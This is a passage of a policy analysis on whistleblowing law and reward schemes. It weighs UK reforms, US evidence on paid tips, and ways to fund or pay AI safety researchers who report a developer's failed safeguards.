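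One question in the consultation is whether the existing list of wrongdoing covers AI adequately. A new item could settle whether a 5% chance of mass harm qualifies, for example by covering a "real risk" of serious injury from an AI system. But a list that names one technology can date quickly, and employers might argue that the older items do not cover AI at all. Parliament could avoid both problems by replacing "likely to be endangered" with "at real risk" for every kind of danger.

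The UK government is considering whether to remove the requirement that a worker reporting to a regulator reasonably believes the information to be substantially true. A worker who had seen only part of the test results could then report sooner. Regulators might receive more mistaken reports and companies might face more unfounded inquiries, but the worker would still need a reasonable belief that the information tended to show wrongdoing.

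The law could give reports to trade unions their own protection. Today, a worker who tells a union official may have to meet the strict conditions for wider disclosure. Union officials can help a frightened employee write a clear report, but they also negotiate with the employer over pay and conditions, so a company could fear that they would use confidential test results as leverage.

Allowing fourteen days to apply for interim relief, a week more than now, would give the researcher until 28 December to find a lawyer and prepare the evidence. An earlier commission on whistleblowing wanted to allow 21 days and extend interim relief to detriments, according to Personnel Today. The objection about salary bills is weak here because a later deadline would not make the test easier to pass. The change would mainly help people who have strong cases but miss the current deadline.

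The government does not propose to remove the public interest test, though it is considering clearer guidance on it. Osborne Clarke's summary also mentions no plan to align the two causation tests, which the same commission had recommended, or to reverse the burden of proof, a suggestion recorded in *Appendices A to K*. Reversing the burden would probably help the researcher more than an extra week for interim relief, because the company holds most of the emails about why it acted. The main argument against it is that a poor performer who expects dismissal could send a safety report first and force the employer to justify itself. An employer with honest reasons can usually do that from its own records. If the researcher was a poor colleague, those records should include complaints from before 16 November.

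## Whether paying whistleblowers works: the evidence

Protection from retaliation can at best return whistleblowers to the position they were in before they reported. Reward schemes are meant to leave them better off by paying for information about wrongdoing, often with a share of the money the authorities recover. The Directive does not require EU countries to offer rewards, and Britain has only limited schemes, so most of the evidence comes from the United States.

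Nearly all the evidence comes from two American laws. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 and strengthened in 1986, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government. The Department of Justice investigates in secret and decides whether to join the case. A successful whistleblower keeps 15–25% of the recovery if the department joins, and 25–30% if it does not. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person instead sends a tip to the SEC or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. If the tip leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the person 10–30% of what it collects. The CFTC pays the same percentages.

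A reward scheme can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It might bring in more reports but worse ones, draw staff away from a company channel that would have fixed the problem sooner, or put off people who would have reported without payment.

### The British regulators' 2014 note

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which had investigated British banks after a series of scandals, asked for research into American rewards for whistleblowers. That autumn the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) visited the American agencies involved, and the FCA seconded an official to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) concludes that rewards "will not encourage whistleblowing" and recommends better procedures inside firms instead.

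The two regulators objected that only the few people whose information led to a fine would benefit, and that the scheme would be expensive to run and generate large legal fees. They also argued that rewards might tempt people to pass on rumours, to lure colleagues into insider dealing and then report them, or to bypass their employer. A court might distrust a witness who stood to gain, and the public might resent large payments to bankers for doing their duty.

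The evidence behind this was thin. The regulators relied mostly on conversations with American agencies, at a time when the SEC had been taking tips for about two years and had paid hardly anyone. They found no empirical evidence that rewards increased reporting, and treated that lack of evidence as a reason to predict that rewards would fail. They also set aside the False Claims Act, which had offered rewards in their modern form for 27 years, because it covers only fraud against the government.

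Fewer than 1% of whistleblowing cases at the two British regulators led to a financial penalty, because the regulators dealt with most problems through supervision. A scheme that pays rewards out of penalties would have paid almost none of the whistleblowers, however useful their information.

In June 2018 two campaign groups sent the Bank of England a report on the note, and Woods (2018), the PRA's chief executive, replied the following month. *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), by a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, is the fullest answer to the note. Lockhart reviewed the research, interviewed 39 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, and tested each of the note's objections. She concludes that most of the feared harms either have not appeared in North America or can be limited by good design. She agrees with the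 regulators that rewards help only a few whistleblowers and cannot replace protection. Some of the people who praised the programmes to her had run them or earned fees from them, so the studies she cites are stronger evidence than the interviews.

### The number of reports

The SEC received 3,001 tips in its programme's first full year and 18,354 in fiscal 2023. Growth of this kind is not enough to show that rewards increase reporting, because the programme was also becoming better known and reporting might have grown anyway. Lockhart nonetheless treats it as clear evidence. According to the 2014 note, the number of whistleblowing cases that the FCA recorded rose by 55% in 2012 and by another 42% in 2013, so British reports more than doubled in two years without any new rewards.

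A few people can also distort the count. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), two individuals sent about 12,000 of that year's tips and even more the year before. The table combines figures from that report and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) with the total for 2024 that Beri and Baker quote.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
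|---|---|---|
| All tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| From the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| From everyone else | under 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awards | over $255 million | over $60 million |

The total number of tips rose by only 8%, but excluding those two people, it rose by more than a third. Awards fell by three-quarters that year, so tips do not seem to follow payouts closely, at least in the short run.

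Studies that compare settings with different rewards are more informative. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where False Claims Act suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference is large, but few of the frauds were in healthcare, and hospitals differ from other companies in more than the rewards available to staff.

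The best field evidence on the size of rewards comes from Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021). *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* examines 5,138 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. American appeals courts bind only the lower courts in their own region, so three of their rulings made suing more profitable in some regions but not others. One of these rulings let whistleblowers recover more than the damages they had first claimed. The study compared the change in the number of suits in the affected courts with the change elsewhere over the same period. The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The average court received about three a year, so this is roughly one extra suit per court every five years.

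This design avoids the problem with the SEC's figures, because a general rise in reporting would have shown up in every region. But it compares larger rewards with smaller ones, so it cannot show what happens when a country introduces rewards for the first time. Across American states with their own false claims laws, stronger incentives also do not seem to have increased the number of suits or changed their overall quality.

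A successful scheme could eventually receive fewer good tips, because companies that expect their staff to report them may commit less fraud. Lockhart cites a 2022 study by Berger and Lee, which found that accounting fraud at large companies became 12–22% less likely after the SEC and CFTC programmes began. If that is right, counting reports misses much of the benefit.

### The quality of reports

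Most people who ask for a reward do not get one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and turned down 275. It also barred five claimants from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims. Fewer than 30% of the False Claims Act suits in Dey and colleagues' sample ended in a settlement. In an earlier paper on the same law, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) wrote that a settlement rate of only 30% raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations.

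People also make weak claims without being paid, so a low success rate does not show that money caused them. The 2021 study provides better evidence because it measured what changed when rewards grew. The Department of Justice's investigations became 36.5% longer in the affected courts, it joined 3.2% more of the cases, and the proportion that settled rose by 3%. If larger rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, we would expect the department to have dismissed more cases quickly.

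Dey and colleagues note another possible reason why the department joined more cases. One of the three rulings took away its power to veto settlements in cases it had not joined, so it might have joined more cases in that region to stop whistleblowers and companies from making deals at the government's expense. The researchers checked whether the department had become more active in general by looking at fraud suits that it brought itself, and found smaller effects there. That check cannot rule out this explanation, because the ruling affected only whistleblowers' suits. The study is good evidence that larger rewards did not flood the courts with baseless suits, but weaker evidence that they improved the average case.

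Whistleblowers seem to make enforcement more effective. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that their involvement was associated with higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. However, staff may be more likely to report serious frauds, which would produce the same pattern. The study also doesn't measure whether paying whistleblowers makes a difference.

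The SEC received 18,354 tips in 2023, which Lockhart calculates is more than 70 every working day for a team of 30 to 50 people. Officials told her that they rely on lawyers to screen tips and give priority to those from lawyers they trust. Those lawyers usually take 33–40% of the reward, so the 2014 note's prediction of large legal fees was correct. Lockhart cites research by Platt, who found that about a quarter of the people the SEC rewarded had lawyers who used to work there. Platt also found that about 40% of the SEC's rewards went to outsiders, including investors who profit when a company's shares fall and who might have published the information anyway.

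The programmes still appear to pay for themselves. Lockhart quotes an estimate that the CFTC's programme produced a surplus of more than $2.6 billion in its first decade, after awards and about $21 million in running costs. But this estimate includes all the money recovered in cases that involved a whistleblower, even money the agency might have recovered without one.

There is little sign of the entrapment that the British regulators feared. Lockhart cites a study that found no instance in more than 10,000 cases, but the study comes from the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for rewards. False reports could do more damage if regulators believed them. Beri and Baker, drawing on an economic model by Givati, explain that a company has less reason to obey the law if it expects to be fined either way. They conclude that an office can cope with many false tips as long as few of them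 succeed.

### Internal channels

If rewards persuade staff to report externally without telling their employer first, companies lose a chance to fix problems early. The 2014 note gave this risk as a main reason for rejecting rewards but included no data on it.

Dey and colleagues could test it for the suits whose court documents they obtained. Just over half of the employees had told their employer before suing, and the three rulings did not significantly change that proportion. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large shift away from internal reporting is unlikely. Suits by employees who had not reported internally were slightly more likely to settle, at about 30% compared with 25%. This does not fit well with the idea that people who bypass their employer mainly want a quick payment.

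This evidence comes from court records, which include only people who sued. If an employee tells a manager about a fraud and the company stops it, no suit follows and the case is missing from the data. Rewards could make such cases rarer without changing the proportion of claimants who had reported internally. A law review article by Iwasaki, which Lockhart cites, found that American rewards also increased internal reporting, possibly because companies improved their own channels to hear about problems before the regulator did.

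The quality of the employer's internal reporting channel may matter more than the reward. In the 2019 paper, Heese and colleagues found that whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weak governance, and that those companies were less likely to investigate. In Ontario, which also rewards securities tips, 63% of whistleblowers had first reported internally. Of these, 84% went to the regulator because they believed nobody had acted on their concerns.

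The SEC also gives whistleblowers a financial reason to use internal channels, since doing so can increase their award. It can reduce the award of anyone who interferes with a company's reporting system, but it made no such reductions in fiscal 2025.

### Moral motives

Psychologists and economists have long suspected that payment can weaken a person's other reasons for doing something, an effect called crowding out. Someone who would report a dangerous product out of conscience might hesitate if colleagues could accuse them of doing it for the money. A small payment might also suggest that the matter is trivial. This is hard to test with field data because researchers can't observe when people decide not to report, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

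*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) reports a survey of more than 2,000 employees about how they would respond to illegal conduct at work. Different groups read about different legal incentives, including a duty to report, protection from retaliation, and rewards of various sizes. When people already felt strongly about the wrongdoing, money added little to their willingness to report it. For less serious offences, a $1,000 reward could discourage reporting, but this effect largely disappeared when the reward was big enough.

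The respondents did not have a job at stake, which limits what their answers can show. Lockhart cites an analysis of many earlier studies by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, who found that people's ethical judgement predicts whether they intend to report but not whether they do. A survey may therefore overstate how much reporting conscience prompts when a career is at risk, and so how much of it payments could crowd out.

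In a laboratory experiment with real money, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, let participants report a manager who had broken the rules in a way that benefited the firm and harmed the public. Rewards substantially increased reporting and did little to weaken the effect of other people's approval or disapproval. The researchers also varied how well the public understood the harm. The prospect of public judgement encouraged whistleblowing when the public could see the harm clearly and discouraged it when they could not. Because the sums were small and nobody risked a career, the experiment is better evidence of how these motives interact than of how large a reward should be.

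Rewards with a minimum threshold can discourage people from reporting smaller frauds. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017), in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, tested a scheme like the SEC's, which pays nothing unless sanctions exceed $1 million. People who thought a fraud was probably too small to earn a reward were less willing to report it than people who had not heard of any reward. The offer seems to have made them think about the money, which gave them no reason to report a small fraud. This experiment also used a hypothetical case, but the effect is a concern for any scheme in which most reports will earn nothing.

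South Korea's experience also suggests that small rewards are a mistake. Its cartel-reporting scheme offered up to about $19,000 in 2002 and, according to Lockhart, produced fewer than ten reports in its first four years. The government gradually raised the maximum to $2.8 million by 2012, and the country became one of the most active enforcers against cartels, though other changes in enforcement may have contributed.

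On balance, rewards can crowd out moral motives, but this is avoidable. In a 2023 review of experiments cited by Beri and Baker, Wallmeier found that rewards generally increase reporting but that studies disagree on whether they weaken moral motives. The danger is greatest when the payment is small or unlikely and the person already cares about the harm.

### Beri and Baker's 30 cases

Beri and Baker's study is one of the few on AI whistleblowing, although none of its cases is about AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and 73% happened in the United States. Beri typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a case, using interviews, news articles and academic sources to fill in 58 items of information.

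| Apparent motive | Cases | Share | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 87% | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 33% | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 27% | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 27% | 3 |
| Social status | 1 | 3% | 10 |

Most people had more than one motive, so the shares add up to well over 100%. Between 7% and 37% seem to have acted for moral reasons alone. Financial motives could include a reward from outside or a benefit from the person's own organisation, such as an auditor might expect for finding a problem. Money may have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

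Motives are difficult to judge from newspaper articles, because whistleblowers and sympathetic reporters both prefer noble ones. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at what colleagues in the same position did. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers who could have earned False Claims Act rewards but said they were motivated mainly by integrity, justice and altruism. That study relied on the whistleblowers' own accounts, so it may have the same bias.

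The sample is also small, at 30 cases, and it is not a fair selection of all whistleblowers, because it includes only well-known ones who succeeded in drawing attention to the wrongdoing. Even if it were a fair selection, the true share with a financial motive could lie anywhere between about 14% and 44%.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any penalty. They argue that the 27% figure is not evidence against rewards, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. That is fair, but for the same reason the data are not evidence for rewards either. Testing whether money persuades people to report would require data on those who kept quiet.

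Suppose that 100 people discover wrongdoing and 30 report it. The other 70 might be frightened people who would speak up for £1 million, or people whom no sum would persuade. Records of the 30 can't show which is true, because they would look the same in both cases. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation. They collected what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but judged the information too sparse to publish.

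Beri and Baker's case for paying whistleblowers therefore relies mainly on other people's work: Wallmeier's review, Givati's models and the SEC's record. In Givati's models, the best reward rises with what the whistleblower stands to lose and with what the company gains by breaking the law. Beri and Baker reason that both are unusually high in AI, which is plausible, but they measure neither. The SEC's record shows that a large programme can collect a great deal of money, though the uncertainties about cause described earlier still apply.

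Their data support some of their other recommendations more directly. At least 43% of these whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on a report. Both shares could be as high as 83%, because the sources often did not mention the subject. These people reported despite their concerns, so such concerns are probably at least as common among those who stayed silent. An office that protects people and visibly follows up on their reports would address both concerns, whether or not it also paid them.

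### From fraud to a dangerous model

Fraud usually involves a sum of money that a court can measure and recover. The London researcher is trying to prevent a harm, and if the warning works, there may be nothing to recover. If a regulator reads the report in November and the developer agrees to repair the safeguards before the release, no one is hurt or fined, and the researcher's percentage is worth nothing. If the researcher instead waits until the model has helped someone attack a hospital, the developer might be fined £20 million, and a 20% share would be £4 million.

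An American-style scheme would therefore pay most for reports that come too late to prevent harm. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. But halving a £4 million award would still leave the researcher with £2 million more than an early warning would have earned. National Law Review's *A Good Start* (2025) argues that rewards align the interests of whistleblowers and regulators, since both gain from a successful case. In AI safety, though, the public's main interest is in preventing harm, which a share of a penalty does not reward.

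The American evidence also comes from people with less to lose. Dey and colleagues found that False Claims Act whistleblowers had long-run incomes up to 8.6% lower than those of similar co-workers, a difference of about $6,500 a year. They put the average expected reward at about $140,000, allowing for the large majority of suits that earn nothing. Most of the employees in their sample held ordinary positions.

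The researcher's loss after a dismissal was about £1.4 million in pay and equity. In the American study, 37% of the employees who had reported internally said their employer then fired them. If the researcher runs the same risk, the expected loss is about £530,000. If the chance of a reward is 18.5%, the average settlement rate in that study, the reward would have to be £2.9 million for the researcher to break even. If the reward is 20% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be more than £14 million. The researcher would need a smaller reward if a tribunal awarded good compensation, and a larger one if they disliked risk.

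Payment is also slow and depends on enforcement policy. The average successful whistleblower in Dey and colleagues' sample waited four years to be paid, too long to help a researcher who has just lost a salary. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of that fiscal year, though it later resumed paying. Over the whole year, its enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), which leaves less money for future awards. The CFTC has been more generous, granting 15 awards worth over $158 million, according to Fuson's *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (2026). AI staff could not predict whether a new agency would follow the SEC's pattern or the CFTC's.

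An investigator can usually establish from a company's accounts whether a fraud took place, but a forecast about AI is harder to check. If a researcher warns of a 5% chance of mass deaths and the release goes ahead safely, the warning may still have been correct. If the researcher instead reports that a model's safeguards failed in about 30% of 200 tests, a regulator can repeat the tests. An AI scheme could therefore reward accurate information about a model much more reliably than accurate forecasts.

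The experiments on motives suggest that conscience will be a stronger motive for reporting in AI than in finance. Lockhart cites the argument that financial wrongdoing does a little harm to many people, whereas safety violations have victims whom people can picture. A researcher who imagines patients in a hospital without power may need protection more than money, and a small reward could be counterproductive. But before a model is released, the victims are hypothetical and the public may not understand the danger. In Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's experiment, the prospect of public judgement discouraged people from speaking up under those conditions, while money still encouraged them.

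The American findings apply best when a developer lies about its safeguards to investors or a government customer, because there is a false statement to prove and money to recover, and an insider is likely to have the documents. They apply least to a company that is honestly and lawfully training a dangerous model for its own use, since no authority can impose a penalty that would fund a reward.

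## How a reward scheme for AI reports could be built

Britain pays informants only for information about tax and cartels, though ministers propose to add economic crime. None of these schemes would pay the London researcher for a warning about failed safeguards, but their rules show what the designers of an AI scheme would have to decide.

### Rewards for tax and cartel information

HMRC, the UK tax authority, has long paid informants at its discretion. According to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025), it used no set formula and typically paid small sums, totalling about £1 million in 2023/24. In November 2025 it launched a more generous scheme for large cases. According to HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, the scheme offers 15–30% of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if the information brings in at least £1.5 million. The smallest reward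 in that range is £225,000, but HMRC can still decide to pay nothing.

HMRC does not pay people who planned the evasion, people who report anonymously, or people who are legally required to disclose the information or keep it secret. It also excludes civil servants and government contractors who learned of the evasion through that work. An AI scheme with the same rules would exclude the AI Security Institute's staff and the outside evaluators it hires.

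The Competition and Markets Authority pays for information about cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors. In 2023 it raised its maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000. Cartels usually fix prices, but in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. If AI developers secretly agreed to limit their safeguards in the same way, an insider might qualify for a British cartel reward, but the scheme would not cover a single company that neglected its safeguards on its own.

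The Directive neither requires nor forbids rewards. Article 20 lets governments give whistleblowers financial help during legal proceedings. The EU's 2014 regulation on market abuse expressly allows member states to pay for new information that leads to a penalty, if the person had no existing duty to report it. The AI Act contains no such provision.

### The Serious Fraud Office proposal

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes serious fraud, bribery and corruption in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its former director, Nick Ephgrave, campaigned for American-style rewards for whistleblowers. In July 2026 the government published a review of fraud law by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, who supported such rewards for reports of any economic crime. Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026) recounts his warning of "a drain of information" to the United States,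 where 744 UK nationals gave tips to reward programmes between 2012 and 2023. Some of those tips probably concerned American companies, so the SFO could not have used all of them.

Fisher wants the SFO to set the size of rewards and an independent panel to hear whistleblowers' complaints. He also called for care over who is eligible, and for two new crimes: knowingly making a false report under the scheme, and harassing or intimidating a whistleblower (Law Gazette, 2026).

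The consultation that opened on 12 October covers eligibility, caps on rewards and the two offences, according to Ward-Brennan (2026) in *'Moral hazard'*. The government's consultation page, *Whistleblowing*, says people could qualify wherever they live and wherever the information comes from. The Dublin engineer or a colleague in California could therefore apply.

Some lawyers object to paying whistleblowers at all. Jo Mackie of Michelmores told Ward-Brennan that the scheme was "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question a paid whistleblower's motives. Ian Hargreaves of Quillon Law said many people see whistleblowing as a public duty, not a way to make money. Mondaq's *Budget 2025 HMRC whistleblower scheme a welcome change* argues that whistleblowers often damage their careers and deserve compensation, and that Britain's combination of no rewards and limited protection is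 "the worst of all worlds". Motive also matters less when an investigator can check the information. If a regulator repeats a researcher's tests and the safeguards fail again, the failure is established regardless of the researcher's motive.

Juries are a harder problem, because a defence barrister could ask a whistleblower in court how much they stand to receive if the jury convicts. The Mondaq article replies that the SFO wants intelligence rather than evidence, and that the whistleblower may never have to testify because the tip tells investigators which documents to look for. But Ashurst points out that far more cases go to trial in the UK than in the US, and asks what happens if a whistleblower has to give evidence. An AI fraud case would rest largely on the developer's test logs and its messages to investors, though the prosecution might still need an insider to explain who had read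 the logs.

Lawyers also worry that rewards will damage trust inside companies by drawing reports away from internal channels. American court records show no large shift of this kind, at least among people who sued. The SFO could also copy the SEC's rule for employees who report internally first. If they go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their information as having arrived on the date of the internal report, so they do not lose a reward to someone who went to the regulator before them.

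Support for the UK plan to pay whistleblowers seems to be growing. White-collar crime lawyers quoted in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (Hodge, 2026) call it significant and "inevitable". However, Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* reports that the plan will need the full backing of Ephgrave's successor as head of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), whom the government has yet to choose.

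### Which AI misconduct the SFO scheme could reach

The Serious Fraud Office's (SFO) proposed scheme would reward information that leads to a corporate conviction (Hodge, 2026, *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes*). It would suit an employee who knows that an AI developer has lied for money. The SFO might have a fraud case if the developer raised £500 million by telling investors that its safeguards worked when its own tests showed a 30% failure rate, or if it gave a hospital false test results to win a contract.

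A new offence makes such cases easier to bring. Since September 2025, a large company has been criminally liable if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the board knew about the fraud.

The scheme would not cover releasing a dangerous model without deceiving anyone, training a model unsafely, breaking a safety promise that misled nobody, or breaching the AI Act without dishonesty. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for reporting that a developer misled its investors, but not for reporting that it endangered patients. The proposed crime of harassing a whistleblower would have the same limit because it would protect only people who report under the scheme.

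It would matter a great deal to AI staff whether the scheme pays only after a conviction and how it treats people who took part in the wrongdoing. Companies often settle SFO cases through deferred prosecution agreements, in which the company pays a penalty and prosecutors suspend the charges. A whistleblower in such a case would get nothing if the scheme required a conviction. Ashurst notes that people who took part in the wrongdoing often have the best information, but that Ephgrave did not seem to want to pay culpable insiders. HMRC's narrower exclusion, for people who planned and started the wrongdoing, would still allow a reward for a junior engineer who wrote a misleading test summary on a manager's orders.

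### What a share of an AI Act fine would be worth

Beri and Baker want a central whistleblower office for AI to pay more than the 10–30% of the penalty that American agencies pay, unless AI fines are large enough to make up for a lower percentage. The reward must stay below the fine. If a company paid a €10 million fine and the whistleblower received €12 million, the two could plan the offence together and split the extra €2 million.

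Whether such a reward is enough depends on four quantities. Let *F* be the fine, *s* the whistleblower's share, *p* the probability that the report leads to a fine and a reward, and *L* the whistleblower's expected loss. Someone who cared only about money would report if

*p* × *s* × *F* > *L*.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines should be well below the maximum.

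At an assumed exchange rate of £1 to €1.15, the researcher's £2 million of unvested equity is worth €2.3 million, which is *L* if dismissal is certain. If the risk is 37%, as in the American study of False Claims Act suits, *L* is about €850,000. Both figures exclude lost salary and any compensation from a tribunal.

The Commission has had the power to fine these companies only since August 2026, so the estimates of *p* come from US whistleblower schemes. DLA Piper (2025) reports that 0.5% of SEC whistleblowers receive a reward. That figure includes many weak tips, so the table also uses 20% for a well-documented report, which is close to the average chance of payment in the False Claims Act study.

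| Fine (*F*) | Chance of a reward (*p*) | Expected reward at 10% | Expected reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million (the maximum) | 0.5% | €150,000 | €450,000 |
| €300 million | 20% | €6 million | €18 million |
| €30 million | 0.5% | €15,000 | €45,000 |
| €30 million | 20% | €600,000 | €1.8 million |

With a 20% chance of the maximum fine, even a 10% share more than covers the researcher's equity. With the same chance of a €30 million fine, a 10% share does not cover the smaller loss of €850,000. A 30% share does, but it does not cover the larger loss if dismissal is certain. At a 0.5% chance of a fine, no reward in the table is enough.

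Tripling the share triples the expected reward, but raising *p* from 0.5% to 20% multiplies it by 40. An office that investigates good reports quickly and thoroughly may therefore attract more of them than one that advertises a higher percentage. This supports Beri and Baker's recommendation to fund and staff the office properly. However, a low cap could cancel these gains. If the law capped rewards at £250,000, the most the competition authority pays, a 20% chance of the full amount would be worth only £50,000.

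The EU would probably need new legislation to pay rewards for AI reports, because the Commission's fines go into the EU budget. The UK has no AI Act, so it has no equivalent fines to share with whistleblowers.

### When there is no fine

If an early warning prevents an unsafe release, there is no fine, so *F* in the formula is zero and even a 100% share would pay nothing.

Higher percentages make this problem worse. With a 20% chance of the maximum fine, raising the share from 10% to 30% increases the expected reward for waiting from €6 million to €18 million, while an early warning still earns nothing. Larger fines also increase the reward for waiting, although Beri and Baker rightly argue that penalties must exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.

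Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making companies liable earlier, for example by fining a developer that hides failed safety tests from a regulator before release. Staff who reported the concealment could then earn a reward, but staff at a company that openly takes a dangerous risk would still earn nothing for preventing it.

### Payments that do not depend on a fine

**Fixed awards.** A regulator could pay a published sum once its experts confirm a specified finding, such as safeguards that fail in more than 10% of attempts to plan an attack on a hospital. The researcher's expected loss of equity is £740,000 (37% of £2 million). If the experts have an 80% chance of confirming the finding, the researcher would need an award of £925,000 to break even. Better legal protection would lower that figure. If a dismissed researcher had a 70% chance of recovering the equity at a tribunal, the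 expected loss would fall to £222,000 and the break-even award to about £280,000. WilmerHale's *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package* (2024) argues that rewards will achieve little without stronger protection and real penalties for retaliation. The figures above suggest that weak protection would also make rewards more expensive.

In theory, the award could depend on how much harm the report prevented. Suppose a scheme values each avoided death at £2 million and pays 1% of the total. A report that prevented a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths would earn £1 million, and one that prevented a 0.5% chance would earn £100,000. However, a regulator could not check whether 5% or 0.5% was the right forecast. A more practical scheme would pay a fixed bonus if a regulator confirms the danger and the company then delays the release or repairs the model.

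**Legal costs.** A fund could pay for a first meeting with a lawyer in every case, and for a tribunal claim if an independent lawyer thinks it has reasonable prospects. The researcher would then not risk £100,000 on a claim that might fail. The money would also arrive when it is most useful, because a dismissed employee has only seven days to apply for interim relief.

**Income replacement.** The fund could pay a dismissed whistleblower 80% of their salary until they find work or the tribunal decides the case. Over nine months the researcher would receive £108,000. Employers would have to repay the fund only if they lost, which addresses the complaint that interim relief makes companies pay salaries they can never recover.

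**Compensation funds.** A tribunal award may not make up for a career that never recovers, and some people harmed by retaliation have no claim at all. The charity Protect, quoted in AAT's *Deep dive responsible business*, has argued for a system to compensate whistleblowers for the risks they take, whether through employment rights, rewards from regulators or both. The proposed Office of the Whistleblower Bill would set up a fund to support whistleblowers, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*.

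Part of the money for such a fund could come from companies that retaliate. Gitau and colleagues want the American AI whistleblower bill to include a penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to €100 million for a company with revenue of €10 billion. They do not suggest giving the money to whistleblowers, but a fund could use it to compensate someone punished for an early warning, even if the release never happened and nobody broke the AI Act. They also want the bill's remedies to cover equity explicitly. The bill already includes double back pay, which would give the researcher £270,000 for nine months without work, but its remedies might not cover the shares, a much larger loss.

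### Who pays, who decides and who qualifies

The table sets out one way to run each kind of payment.

| Payment | Who pays | Who judges the report or claim | Auditors and compliance staff | False or premature reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed award | Large AI developers, through a levy | Experts who repeat the test | Only if the company ignored or hid their finding | No payment until experts confirm the finding |
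| Payment for preventing harm | The same levy | An expert panel, after the company has acted | As for fixed awards | No payment if the danger was not real |
| Legal costs | A public fund, which recovers costs from employers that lose | An independent lawyer | Eligible like anyone else | Funding stops if the claim becomes hopeless |
| Income replacement | The same fund, which employers repay if they lose | An official at first, then the tribunal | Eligible like anyone else | Honest mistakes cost nothing; liars repay the money |
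| Compensation fund | Employers that retaliate, topped up by the levy | An independent panel | Eligible, as are testing firms that lose contracts | Payment requires a reasonable belief at the time of the report |

A levy on AI developers would be simple to design but hard to pass. Fisher has proposed a levy on online platforms, run by Ofcom, to pay for fighting fraud. Simmons & Simmons doubts that ministers can deliver it, because the main companies are American and the US government supports them against foreign rules. A levy on AI developers would meet the same resistance. Ministers could instead fund rewards from existing penalties. According to Pigott, Fisher also wants to reserve the proceeds of deferred prosecution agreements for the criminal justice system. Part of that money could go to a whistleblower fund.

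Auditors need separate rules because finding faults is their job. Beri and Baker suggest that a full reward may be excessive for people who already have good reasons to report wrongdoing. Also, if an evaluator could earn millions by taking a finding to a regulator before telling the client, developers would give outsiders less access to their models. But excluding auditors altogether would discourage reports from some of the people who know most.

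The SEC generally lets auditors and compliance staff claim a reward only if 120 days have passed since they told the company's senior compliance officers or audit committee, or if going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. 120 days is far too long when a model is three weeks from release. An AI scheme could let an evaluator qualify if the developer has not acted within five working days of being told, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger.

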